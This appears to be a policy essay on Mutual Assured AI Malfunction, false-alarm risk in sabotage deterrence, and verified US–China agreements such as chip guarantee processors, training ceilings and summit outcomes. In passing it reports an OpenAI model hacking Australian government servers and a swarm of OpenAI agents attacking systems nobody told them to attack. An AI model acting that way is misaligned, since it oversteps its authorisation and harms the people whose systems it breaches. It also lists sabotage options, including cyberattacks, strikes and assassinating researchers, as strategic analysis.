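Rivals who cannot verify that they are equal might still be able to deter each other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could be enough, an arrangement they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state that bids for sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, should expect its rivals to disable its project. If every state expects this, none has much reason to bid. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang became Meta's AI chief after the paper came out in March 2025.

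### Why rivals would not wait

A state that built superintelligence could use it to dominate other states. It could also lose control of the AI, which could then destroy them all, including the builder's allies. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to attack before the project is finished.

The attacks would follow an escalation ladder, from covert interference with a training run, through open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres, to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest attacks gives the state bidding for dominance a chance to back down. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also lists harsher steps, such as assassinating leading researchers or exploding a nuclear weapon high above a country to burn out its electronics.

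The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to attack before the rival has done any harm. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND objects that MAIM reverses Cold War logic. Nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on a readiness to strike first to keep the balance stable.

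### What each side has to know

MAIM does not require equal capability. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, lists seven conditions for deterrence of this kind:

1. A dangerous project has to cross some red line.
2. The rival can monitor the line.
3. The rival can communicate it clearly.
4. The rival is believably able to attack.
5. It is believably willing to attack.
6. The threatened loss outweighs the gain from a successful bid.
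7. The bidder weighs costs and benefits.

A state with poor AI models could meet all of these. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an American project, because it has no other way to compete.

The weaker side has to know how close the stronger is to a bid for dominance, which sites to attack, and whether an attack has worked. The stronger side has to know what would trigger an attack, and believe that its rival can detect the trigger and would act. Neither needs to know whose models are better overall, which avoids most of the problems with weights and capability scales. But they do need timely information, because a warning that arrives a few months late may be worthless, even though a measure of parity could still be useful when it is that out of date.

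### Missing a bid and attacking a false one

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either government could time an attack well. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he writes that the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and attack, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or it might fail to notice that a Chinese laboratory had found a much better model design, and do nothing until China had superintelligence.

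Arnold thinks both errors are likely because chips and data centres are easier to watch than algorithms. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Work on superintelligence may also be spread over many laboratories, and progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to report and governments to confirm. A spy who learns enough to judge a rival's progress has probably learned enough to copy some of it, so the rival has good reason to treat monitoring as theft.

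Deception adds to the problem. Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet strength during the missile gap, but under MAIM a government would want to look weaker than it was, to avoid sabotage. It would lie to reassure its rivals, and a rival that discovered the lies might assume the worst about everything else.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a problem for any race to superintelligence, since governments would spy on each other, misread what they found and consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. This is a fair reply to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but the number of false alarms still matters. American intelligence agencies were badly wrong about Soviet missiles for four years, but the US government had no policy of attacking as soon as it believed their forecasts.

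### How many alarms would be real

Suppose a government checks every month for signs of a bid. A bid is under way in 2% of months. The warning signs appear in 90% of the months with a bid and in 10% of the months without one.

In 1,000 months, 20 would have a real bid. The signs would appear in 18 of those months and in 98 of the other 980. Of the 116 alarms, 18, or about 16%, would be real. The government would get roughly 1.4 alarms a year, nearly 1.2 of them false.

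The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Months with a real bid | Real bids caught | Misfires in other months | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 2% | 99% | 10% | 17% |
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 27% |
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 65% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.2% | 90% | 10% | 2% |

Catching nearly every bid barely raises the share of alarms that are real, because most alarms come in the many months without a bid. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% makes about two-thirds of alarms real. Better observation therefore depends mainly on recognising harmless activity. More satellite pictures would help little, because they do not show what a data centre's chips are doing, but a source inside the laboratory could find out.

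The last row shows a problem for MAIM, because successful deterrence makes each alarm less likely to be real. If the threat makes bids ten times rarer but the warning signs stay the same, only about one alarm in 56 is real.

A government might still attack on a weak alarm. Suppose an attack would certainly stop a real bid. If there is a 16% chance that the bid is real, attacking is worthwhile when losing to a successful bid would be more than about 6.4 times as bad as the consequences of the attack. A government that expects to lose its independence could easily think so. From its point of view, it would then be reasonable to launch attacks that are usually mistakes. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, warned of this kind of danger, calling it a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

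The escalation ladder is the best answer to this problem. A government could respond to an alarm with more spying, a private warning or a minor cyber operation before doing anything worse. If it can run further checks that are as accurate as the first and independent of one another, a second alarm raises the chance of a real bid from 16% to 62%, and a third raises it to 94%. But a government that insisted on three alarms would catch only 73% of real bids. The checks also may not be independent. One large new data centre built for innocent reasons could set off alarms based on satellite pictures, electricity use and chip purchases.

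### Drawing a red line

AI research has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney expect the leading power to advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, which strategists call salami slicing. Mazarr and colleagues also see no obvious threshold, so a government might not recognize the critical moment when it came.

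Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at what they call intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with full autonomy, rather than helping people do it as they do now. They think a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation by themselves would clearly justify sabotage. They expect such a process to take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to stop it.

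Abecassis thinks this line is too close to the danger. If recursion took only weeks, a rival might not notice and respond in time. Moving the line back is difficult because abilities tend to improve together. A model trained to be an excellent programmer will probably also be better at AI research, so a line drawn around dangerous research would also cover much ordinary commercial work. After testing a finished model, developers can also improve it in ways they did not foresee, through further training or better software around it.

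The defenders also argue that a vague red line can deter. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Governments could start with a vague line and clarify it in talks. If talks failed, a small act of sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far.

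Experience with the power grid supports both sides of this argument. The vague threat may have helped prevent a blackout, though perhaps no rival wanted to cause one in peacetime. It did not stop Volt Typhoon from entering power companies' networks and staying there for years. Preparation like this is the main worry for MAIM, because a leader that has done everything short of automating its research could then automate it quickly.

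Talks would help more if each side could check what the other told it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states enough leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, since a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could avoid this problem by threatening other targets, such as data centres with no link to superintelligence, until its rival let inspectors in. But this would be blackmail, which governments usually resist.

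### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Frontier AI has obvious weak points. Hendrycks and Khoja note that it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. One defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's post, added that stealing a model is arguably also sabotage, because it narrows the gap between rivals.

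Slowing a project is much easier than stopping it, though. Developers track a model's performance throughout training, so they might notice interference and could go back to an earlier copy. Abecassis points out that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips are spread among several owners and differ in design, and staff who saw an attack spreading could switch off the power. In the war games Abecassis has joined, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but the sabotage only slowed the projects down. A few games are weak evidence about a real conflict, but they show what informed players expected to work.

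Physical attacks would do more damage than cyberattacks but are harder to threaten credibly. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike, so even a cyberattack could be a frightening step for China. The country ahead in AI could therefore deter its rival from carrying out the attacks that were supposed to restrain it.

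Sabotage that usually works may still not deter a state from bidding for superintelligence, because the state risks little beyond the project itself. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to a state and the project costs 10. If a rival's sabotage works four times in five, the state still expects 20 from a bid, twice what it pays. Sabotage would have to work more than nine times in ten to make the bid not worthwhile. The RAND critics similarly argue that a state loses the same thing whether it gives up its project because of a threat or a rival destroys it.

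Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. The state would have to spend money and time protecting its data centres, which would slow its research, and rivals could infer its intentions from its refusal to negotiate. The upper steps of the escalation ladder also threaten much more than the project. They are right that all this makes going ahead less attractive, but at those upper steps the deterrent is mostly the ordinary fear of war between nuclear powers.

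Delaney gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gave a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three would happen. The estimates are his personal judgements, made before the events of 2026.

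### What changed in 2026

METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's pace had doubled. People were still doing the central parts of model training during the speed-up, so the company had not crossed Hendrycks and Khoja's line. A rival waiting for full autonomy would have had no warning as the leader sped up. Even METR's staff, working inside the company, could only roughly estimate the speed-up, and a foreign intelligence agency would normally know far less.

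This evidence supports the critics on red lines. It fits less well with Mazarr's own view that superintelligence will arrive through many small, uneven steps, probably over a longer time than many people expect, so that no single moment will allow one power to dominate. Progress may well remain gradual, but the steps are coming faster, so a rival has less time to judge each one.

Smaller training runs make sabotage harder. About a seventieth of the world's largest AI data centre could carry out 10^26 operations in three months, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed. A developer could move such a run to many other sites. Hendrycks and colleagues foresaw the problem and suggested AI-assisted inspections for a distant future in which AI needs less compute. Arnold replied that the tools for such inspections do not exist and might come too late. His objection looks stronger now that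 smaller runs have arrived.

The effect is limited because automating a whole research programme takes far more chips than training one model. An attacker who could no longer find the right training run might still do great harm by hitting a company's largest sites. But that would destroy much more civilian property and look more like the start of a war than sabotage of one project.

In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Critics of MAIM had argued that striking civilian AI sites was too abnormal to be a credible threat. The attack weakens that argument somewhat, although neither host country has nuclear weapons.

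In August, the idea gained support in Washington's think tanks. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, advises the American government to run an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks. It also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and important performance thresholds. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) reports that the options Stokes raises include cyberattacks and military strikes on Chinese data centres, and that Chinese state media likened using armed force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism. In this version, the leading country would carry out the sabotage, whereas most of the debate about MAIM had been about China attacking American projects.

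A Chinese bid may be unlikely at present, so an alarm about one is more likely to be false. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. China has more reason for alarm about the United States. American companies openly plan to automate their research, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

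Official reactions are harder to find than think-tank papers. Mazarr saw little sign that either government thought in MAIM's terms. American officials assumed that they could stay ahead, and Chinese experts expected a long competition in which using AI widely would matter as much as having the best model. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Before they met again in Washington in September, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of their agenda. On the second day of Xi's visit, according to The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. A regular channel could help the two governments explain what they would find intolerable, but talking about AI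 risk falls far short of accepting each other's right to sabotage.

### Whether a growing lead would end the threat

MAIM can work without parity only while the weaker side can still disrupt the stronger. A growing lead could take that ability away. In cyber operations, the stronger side's models could find and repair flaws in its own data centres faster than the weaker side's models could find new ones. The weaker side's spies might also lose access as the stronger side improved its security. Mazarr argues that a state which reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could then prevent the attack.

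The follower would then have to choose between good evidence and a good chance of success. Suppose that, as the leader improves its defences, the chance that sabotage works falls from 60% after the first of the earlier alarms to 40% after the second and 20% after the third.

| Alarms so far | Chance that the bid is real | Chance that sabotage works | Chance of stopping a real bid |
|---|---|---|---|
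| One | 16% | 60% | 9% |
| Two | 62% | 40% | 25% |
| Three | 94% | 20% | 19% |

A government willing to attack at all would do best to attack after the second alarm, although there would still be a 38% chance that no bid existed. If its ability to disrupt were not shrinking, it could more often wait for the third.

Physical attack depends much less on the quality of the follower's AI. A missile can destroy a data centre whatever model is running inside, unless the leader has an excellent missile defence or has moved its chips somewhere safe. As the leader pulled further ahead, the follower would therefore lose the cheap and deniable forms of sabotage first and be left with attacks that could start a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a government risking that to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think a government would be more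 likely to take the risk if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast, and recall that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba.

The leader could also protect its projects without any help from superintelligence. Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure and promise not to attack China's. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience and would not restrict the pace of AI. They want to make an attack pointless, much as missile submarines did for a nuclear first strike. But Hendrycks and Khoja would treat hardening AI projects as a possible sign of a bid for dominance. If Washington followed this advice while Beijing believed in MAIM, Beijing could see the hardening of American data centres as grounds for an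 attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that losing this ability would be dangerous. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They therefore want states to keep their projects visible and vulnerable to one another. The leader would have to give up some of its protection while it was ahead, and trust its rivals not to attack on a false alarm.

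## Proposals to build a verified balance

Under MAIM, each state has to judge its rival's projects from outside. An agreement with inspections could give both sides better information, but inspectors who learn enough to verify compliance may also learn enough to harm the state they inspect. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this conflict between transparency and security is the main obstacle to limits on weapons. They find the conflict in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Iraq had some reason to suspect the inspectors, since American intelligence reportedly used UN weapons inspections there to eavesdrop on its leaders.

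Suppose an agreement to end an arms race would save each side 10 units. Each inspection has a 40% chance of finding a violation, and neither side will sign unless the overall chance is at least 80%. Three inspections give 78% and four give 87%, so they need four. If each inspection exposes secrets worth 3 units to the inspected state, each side loses 12 units, which is more than the agreement saves, and neither should sign. If each inspection exposes secrets worth only 1 unit, each side loses 4 units and both gain overall.

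Inspections under an AI agreement could reveal secrets, mainly training methods and the locations of data centres. Some proposed agreements try to reduce what inspectors see, while others would publish the secrets or do without inspectors.

### Hardware guarantees

Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving would pass through this processor, which could encrypt the data and use a secret digital key to sign statements about the AI chip's work. The processors in thousands of enclosures could combine their information into one signed statement, for example that a model took fewer than 10^25 operations to train. A rival power would learn that the statement was true without seeing the exact number, the data or the code.

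If someone tried to open an enclosure, the device would erase its key and could no longer sign anything. It could also blow microscopic fuses to destroy the AI chip. The processor would block the chip if it did not get a software update every three months or so.

Governments could use these devices only to verify each other's claims. Any government could then stop reporting at any moment, and the others would notice. Or they could program the devices to block forbidden work, and require signatures from all or most of the parties to change the rules. A country with its own chip factories could still leave the agreement by making chips without the device, but that would take time, and its rivals could react.

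Each bloc would worry that the other had built in a backdoor to evade the rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *Part III* of the same series that each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different outputs. Each bloc could also design the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a reason to make them hard to open.

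Inspectors would also take apart and examine some finished devices. If they examined one in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 sabotaged devices, but only a 0.1% chance of catching a single sabotaged device. Secretly training a large model requires many compromised chips, while extracting a finished model may require only one. The devices are therefore better suited to enforcing limits on training than to guarding a model inside a rival's territory.

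The technology is also not ready, and Patell and Guest note that it might take several years to develop. Until then, the two governments would have to register or replace the millions of chips already in use, none of which has the device.

### Equality or survival

Aarne and Petrie distinguish two assurances a leading state might give. A balance-of-power guarantee would prevent AI from greatly changing the relative strength of the major states. A sovereignty guarantee would let one state pull ahead, provided its AI did not threaten the others' survival, especially by undermining their nuclear deterrents.

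Rivals could try to preserve the balance of power in several ways:

- They could cap training compute, although better methods would keep raising what it buys.
- They could cap the total number of chips in data centres. This would need only good tracking of chip production and sales, without any special hardware.
- They could cap scores on capability tests, if they had tests that a developer could not deliberately fail.
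- They could require leading developers to share their best models.
- They could move all frontier development into one international project.
- They could give each bloc a veto over large new training runs, or over the other's use of its chips.

One proposal would run AI chips on operating licences that expire unless the other bloc renews them. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a less violent version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because the trailing side could threaten to switch off data centres instead of bombing them. A false alarm would also do less damage, since the owner could switch the chips back on. But a government might use the threat to win an unrelated dispute over trade or territory, and a country that depended on AI for its banks and hospitals would be taking a serious risk by agreeing.

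A sovereignty guarantee requires the leader to give up much less. The leader could promise not to build advanced missile defences, for example, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit theirs in 1972. Technologies that nobody has thought of yet are harder to cover. A state might have to open its entire research system to monitoring to show that it was not developing some new way to find submarines or disable missiles. Aarne and Petrie think this would be more feasible than it sounds, though still very intrusive, if AIs running on guaranteed hardware did most of the research.

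Timing also makes a sovereignty guarantee worse for the trailing state. If it accepts a ban only on the threatening technologies foreseeable today, the leader may be so much richer and more advanced when an unforeseen one appears that the trailing state has little left to bargain with. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect trailing states to press early for a balance-of-power guarantee, while their armies and economies still give them leverage. They expect leading states to offer sovereignty guarantees if they can make them believable.

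### Access that the leader cannot withdraw

A leader could also put its model on guarantee-equipped chips that its rival owns, encrypting the weights so that only those chips could decrypt them. The rival could run the model in private but could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards, and the leader could not switch the model off. Foreign customers of Fable 5 had no protection against a shutoff when Anthropic disabled the model in June 2026.

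Sharing the leader's best model with the rival would close the gap in models for as long as the shared model remained the best. The leader would still have more chips, so it could run more copies. The model's safeguards would create another inequality if they blocked the rival from cyber or weapons research that the leader could do with an unrestricted version. The leader would have to worry about distillation, because it could not see whether the rival was using the model's answers to train its own model.

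The arrangement would also have to cover later models. Chips could block the deployment of a new model until its owner had shared it, but Aarne and Petrie consider this hard to do without a trusted third party to hold the model during the handover. They think governments would more likely expect each other to share new models, perhaps at a market price, and would punish those that did not.

### A ceiling on training

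In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, published a full draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips.

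*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a combined system in which states would move their larger clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and use hardware monitors to detect forbidden training. They would also restrict research that raised general AI capabilities or made it easier to train a model across scattered sites. People could keep using existing models.

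The limit on small clusters and the limit on training support each other. At 40% of their peak 8-bit rate, 16 H100s would take about two and a half years to perform 10^24 operations. Ten such clusters working together without losing efficiency would take about 90 days. The draft therefore restricts research on distributed training, and inspectors would also have to look for groups of small sites.

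Research is harder to inspect than chips. Barnett suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly, since relatively few people can advance the frontier and a secret project would struggle to recruit them unnoticed. That method would fail if AI systems took over the research. If states did not trust the monitors on their chips, they could as a last resort turn the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm it. They would also lose the use of their existing models.

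Enforcement depends on violators expecting punishment. Barnett thinks that punishment could, in extreme cases, be military force, so the treaty would retain a threat like MAIM's. Inspections would provide better grounds for carrying out the threat, because an unregistered cluster or a refused visit is clearer evidence of a violation than a satellite picture of a data centre of unknown purpose.

The ceiling would apply equally to both countries, but the United States would keep better models and far more chips. Leading developers have used well over 10^24 operations to train their best models since about 2023, so both countries would keep models that neither could legally replace with larger ones. A trailing government that signed would give up its main ways of catching up, so it would sign only if it feared superintelligence, or losing the race to build it, more than a lasting disadvantage.

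### Open methods under Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would instead make new training methods public while inspectors watch the chips. Openness would reduce the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspectors could not steal methods that were already public.

Open methods would also make chips a better measure of strength, because a hidden lead in methods would disappear once both countries used the same ones. The United States would still have many more chips, so sharing methods alone would not bring parity.

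Each government would have a reason to publish most of its discoveries and keep the best one secret. Inspectors can count chips but cannot easily find an idea that a researcher has not written down. Publishing discoveries also helps anyone with an unmonitored cluster. Plan A therefore depends on finding nearly all the chips even more than MIRI's treaty does, because MIRI would try to keep dangerous methods from being discovered or spread.

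### Restraint without an agreement

A state that leads in AI could try to reassure its rivals without inspections or equal capabilities. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival, even if it could.

Spending money on reassurance would do little to show that a leader is restrained. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 30 to a restrained leader and 100 to an aggressive one, who needs time to reach dominance. The aggressive leader would match any payment the restrained one would make, so rivals could not tell from the payment which kind of leader they faced. Patell and Guest conclude that a useful signal has to make later aggression more expensive or rule it out.

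| American measure | How convincing to a rival |
|---|---|
| Promise publicly to respect sovereignty | Weak: American voters might not punish a broken promise to an adversary |
| Write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how models should behave | Weak alone: developers can rewrite the documents, and models do not always follow them |
| Appoint officials with a record of restraint | Weak: officials leave, and power may change them |
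| Tighten oversight of the most secret weapons programmes | Modest: it may also suggest that new weapons are coming |
| Give Congress more control over first strikes | Modest: an attack might be over before Congress could object |
| Keep many chips in a country that could seize them | Potentially strong: the loss would be immediate, but might be too small to matter |
| Build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | Very strong if a rival could verify it, but highly speculative |

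Details of war-powers law show how easily a promise could fail. One American bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and finish in an hour. A president could also order it as covert action, and exceptions in existing law could keep most of Congress uninformed for a long time.

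Placing chips abroad is the most interesting of the stronger options. The United States could use them remotely for ordinary work, so it would lose little while it kept its promise. If the United States attacked, the host could destroy them. It would be hard to choose an amount large enough to deter a government that expects AI to make it vastly richer, yet small enough for Congress to accept. The host would also need to act before American forces or hackers could stop it.

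None of these measures would be likely to persuade a government that was already convinced that the United States would seek domination.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the most prominent American plan for slowing AI, proposed three steps in September. Companies would admit outside evaluators, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei considered this urgent because AI was speeding up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He wanted more time for safety work while keeping the American lead, rather than parity between rivals.

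In November, Amodei called for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". China would slow down while the United States kept limiting China's chip supply. This could still serve China's interests, since a loss of control over American AI would endanger China too. But it gives Beijing no assurance about what the United States would do with its lead.

Chinese and American teams discussed AI shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The visit, from 23 to 25 September, produced eight published understandings. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next meeting due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed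 to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

The US and Chinese governments used different words for the same agreement. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both texts. The White House version sets up a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a channel for "SI incidents". President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said that both leaders had agreed on the new name, but the Chinese text says "AI" throughout. The difference may be harmless, but a treaty that banned superintelligence would need to define it much more clearly.

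The incident channel could help with false alarms. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by accident, Washington could explain what had happened before Beijing decided how to respond. However, the published text does not limit AI or provide for inspections, and a government can lie over a hotline.

Beijing's language about the relationship stresses equal treatment. The first of Xinhua's eight points calls for "strategic stability on the basis of respect, fairness, and reciprocity", without saying how much AI capability either country should have. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) also linked strategic stability to the leaders' meeting in May and said the meeting had helped make AI talks more pragmatic. These sources show that China wants to talk as an equal, but not that it would accept only equal forces.

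Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi wanted the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that they agreed to set minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence but not its definition. The United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chip exports just before the meeting.

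### Whether a leader would accept equality

Suppose an unrestricted race has a 10% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves both powers with nothing, and otherwise gives the leader 70 of a prize worth 100 and the follower 30. The leader can then expect 63 from racing and the follower 27. An equal division would give each 50, so the follower would accept it but the leader would refuse.

They could still agree on an unequal division. Any safe division that gave the leader between 63 and 73 would be better for both than racing. The leader would accept an equal division only if it thought the chance of disaster was above about 29%. If it expected its advantage to widen, raising its expected share from racing from 70 to 90, that threshold would rise to 44%.

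The follower would worry that a stronger leader might later break an unequal deal, so it may care more about how the deal is guaranteed than about the exact ratio. Models that the leader cannot switch off, a veto over large training runs, and protection for nuclear missile submarines would each give the follower something the leader could not easily take back.

Given these numbers, the most likely bargain is an unequal one with strong assurances for the weaker side. The United States might keep its lead but slow down and accept limits on technologies that threaten the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. China might accept inspections and get secure access to some American models. China has refused to discuss nuclear cuts while its arsenal is much smaller, which suggests that it would resist any AI agreement that only froze the present ratio.

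### How long an agreement will remain possible

Even governments that wanted an agreement might wait too long. Barnett lists 15 developments that could take away their ability to restrain AI, and classes five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. Better training methods are almost impossible to reverse because people cannot unlearn them. So is the creation of a model that could do catastrophic harm or speed up the development of others that could. Training a frontier model may require 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it, and nobody knows how to prove that its owner has deleted every copy. Once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would therefore have to monitor small clusters everywhere.

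The number of untracked chips is also growing, although large data centres still hold most computing power. Governments may make this worse by stockpiling chips before a ban. Barnett cannot say when any of these changes would become decisive, and a government might not recognise the point of no return until after it has passed.

Anthropic's faster research in 2026 supports the warning, because restrictions on human researchers become less effective as AI does more of the work. The political prospects have improved, however, as two years of rising alarm have brought AI into summit meetings. Barnett counts a refusal to accept inspections among the reversible obstacles, since the United States and the Soviet Union opened nuclear sites to each other despite deep distrust. If political obstacles can be reversed and many technical ones can't, governments have good reason to develop ways to verify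 limits before they agree on what to limit.

Barnett's proposed preparations include tracking existing chips, building location reporting into new ones, and exchanging information about data centres and unreleased models. He would also use export controls to keep chip-making concentrated in a few places, which would make production easier to monitor but would hold back China's factories. Beijing is already suspicious of location reporting. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the H20 chip, after American lawmakers had called for tracking devices in exported chips. China would be more likely to accept location reporting if it also applied to chips in American data centres and Chinese engineers could examine the design.
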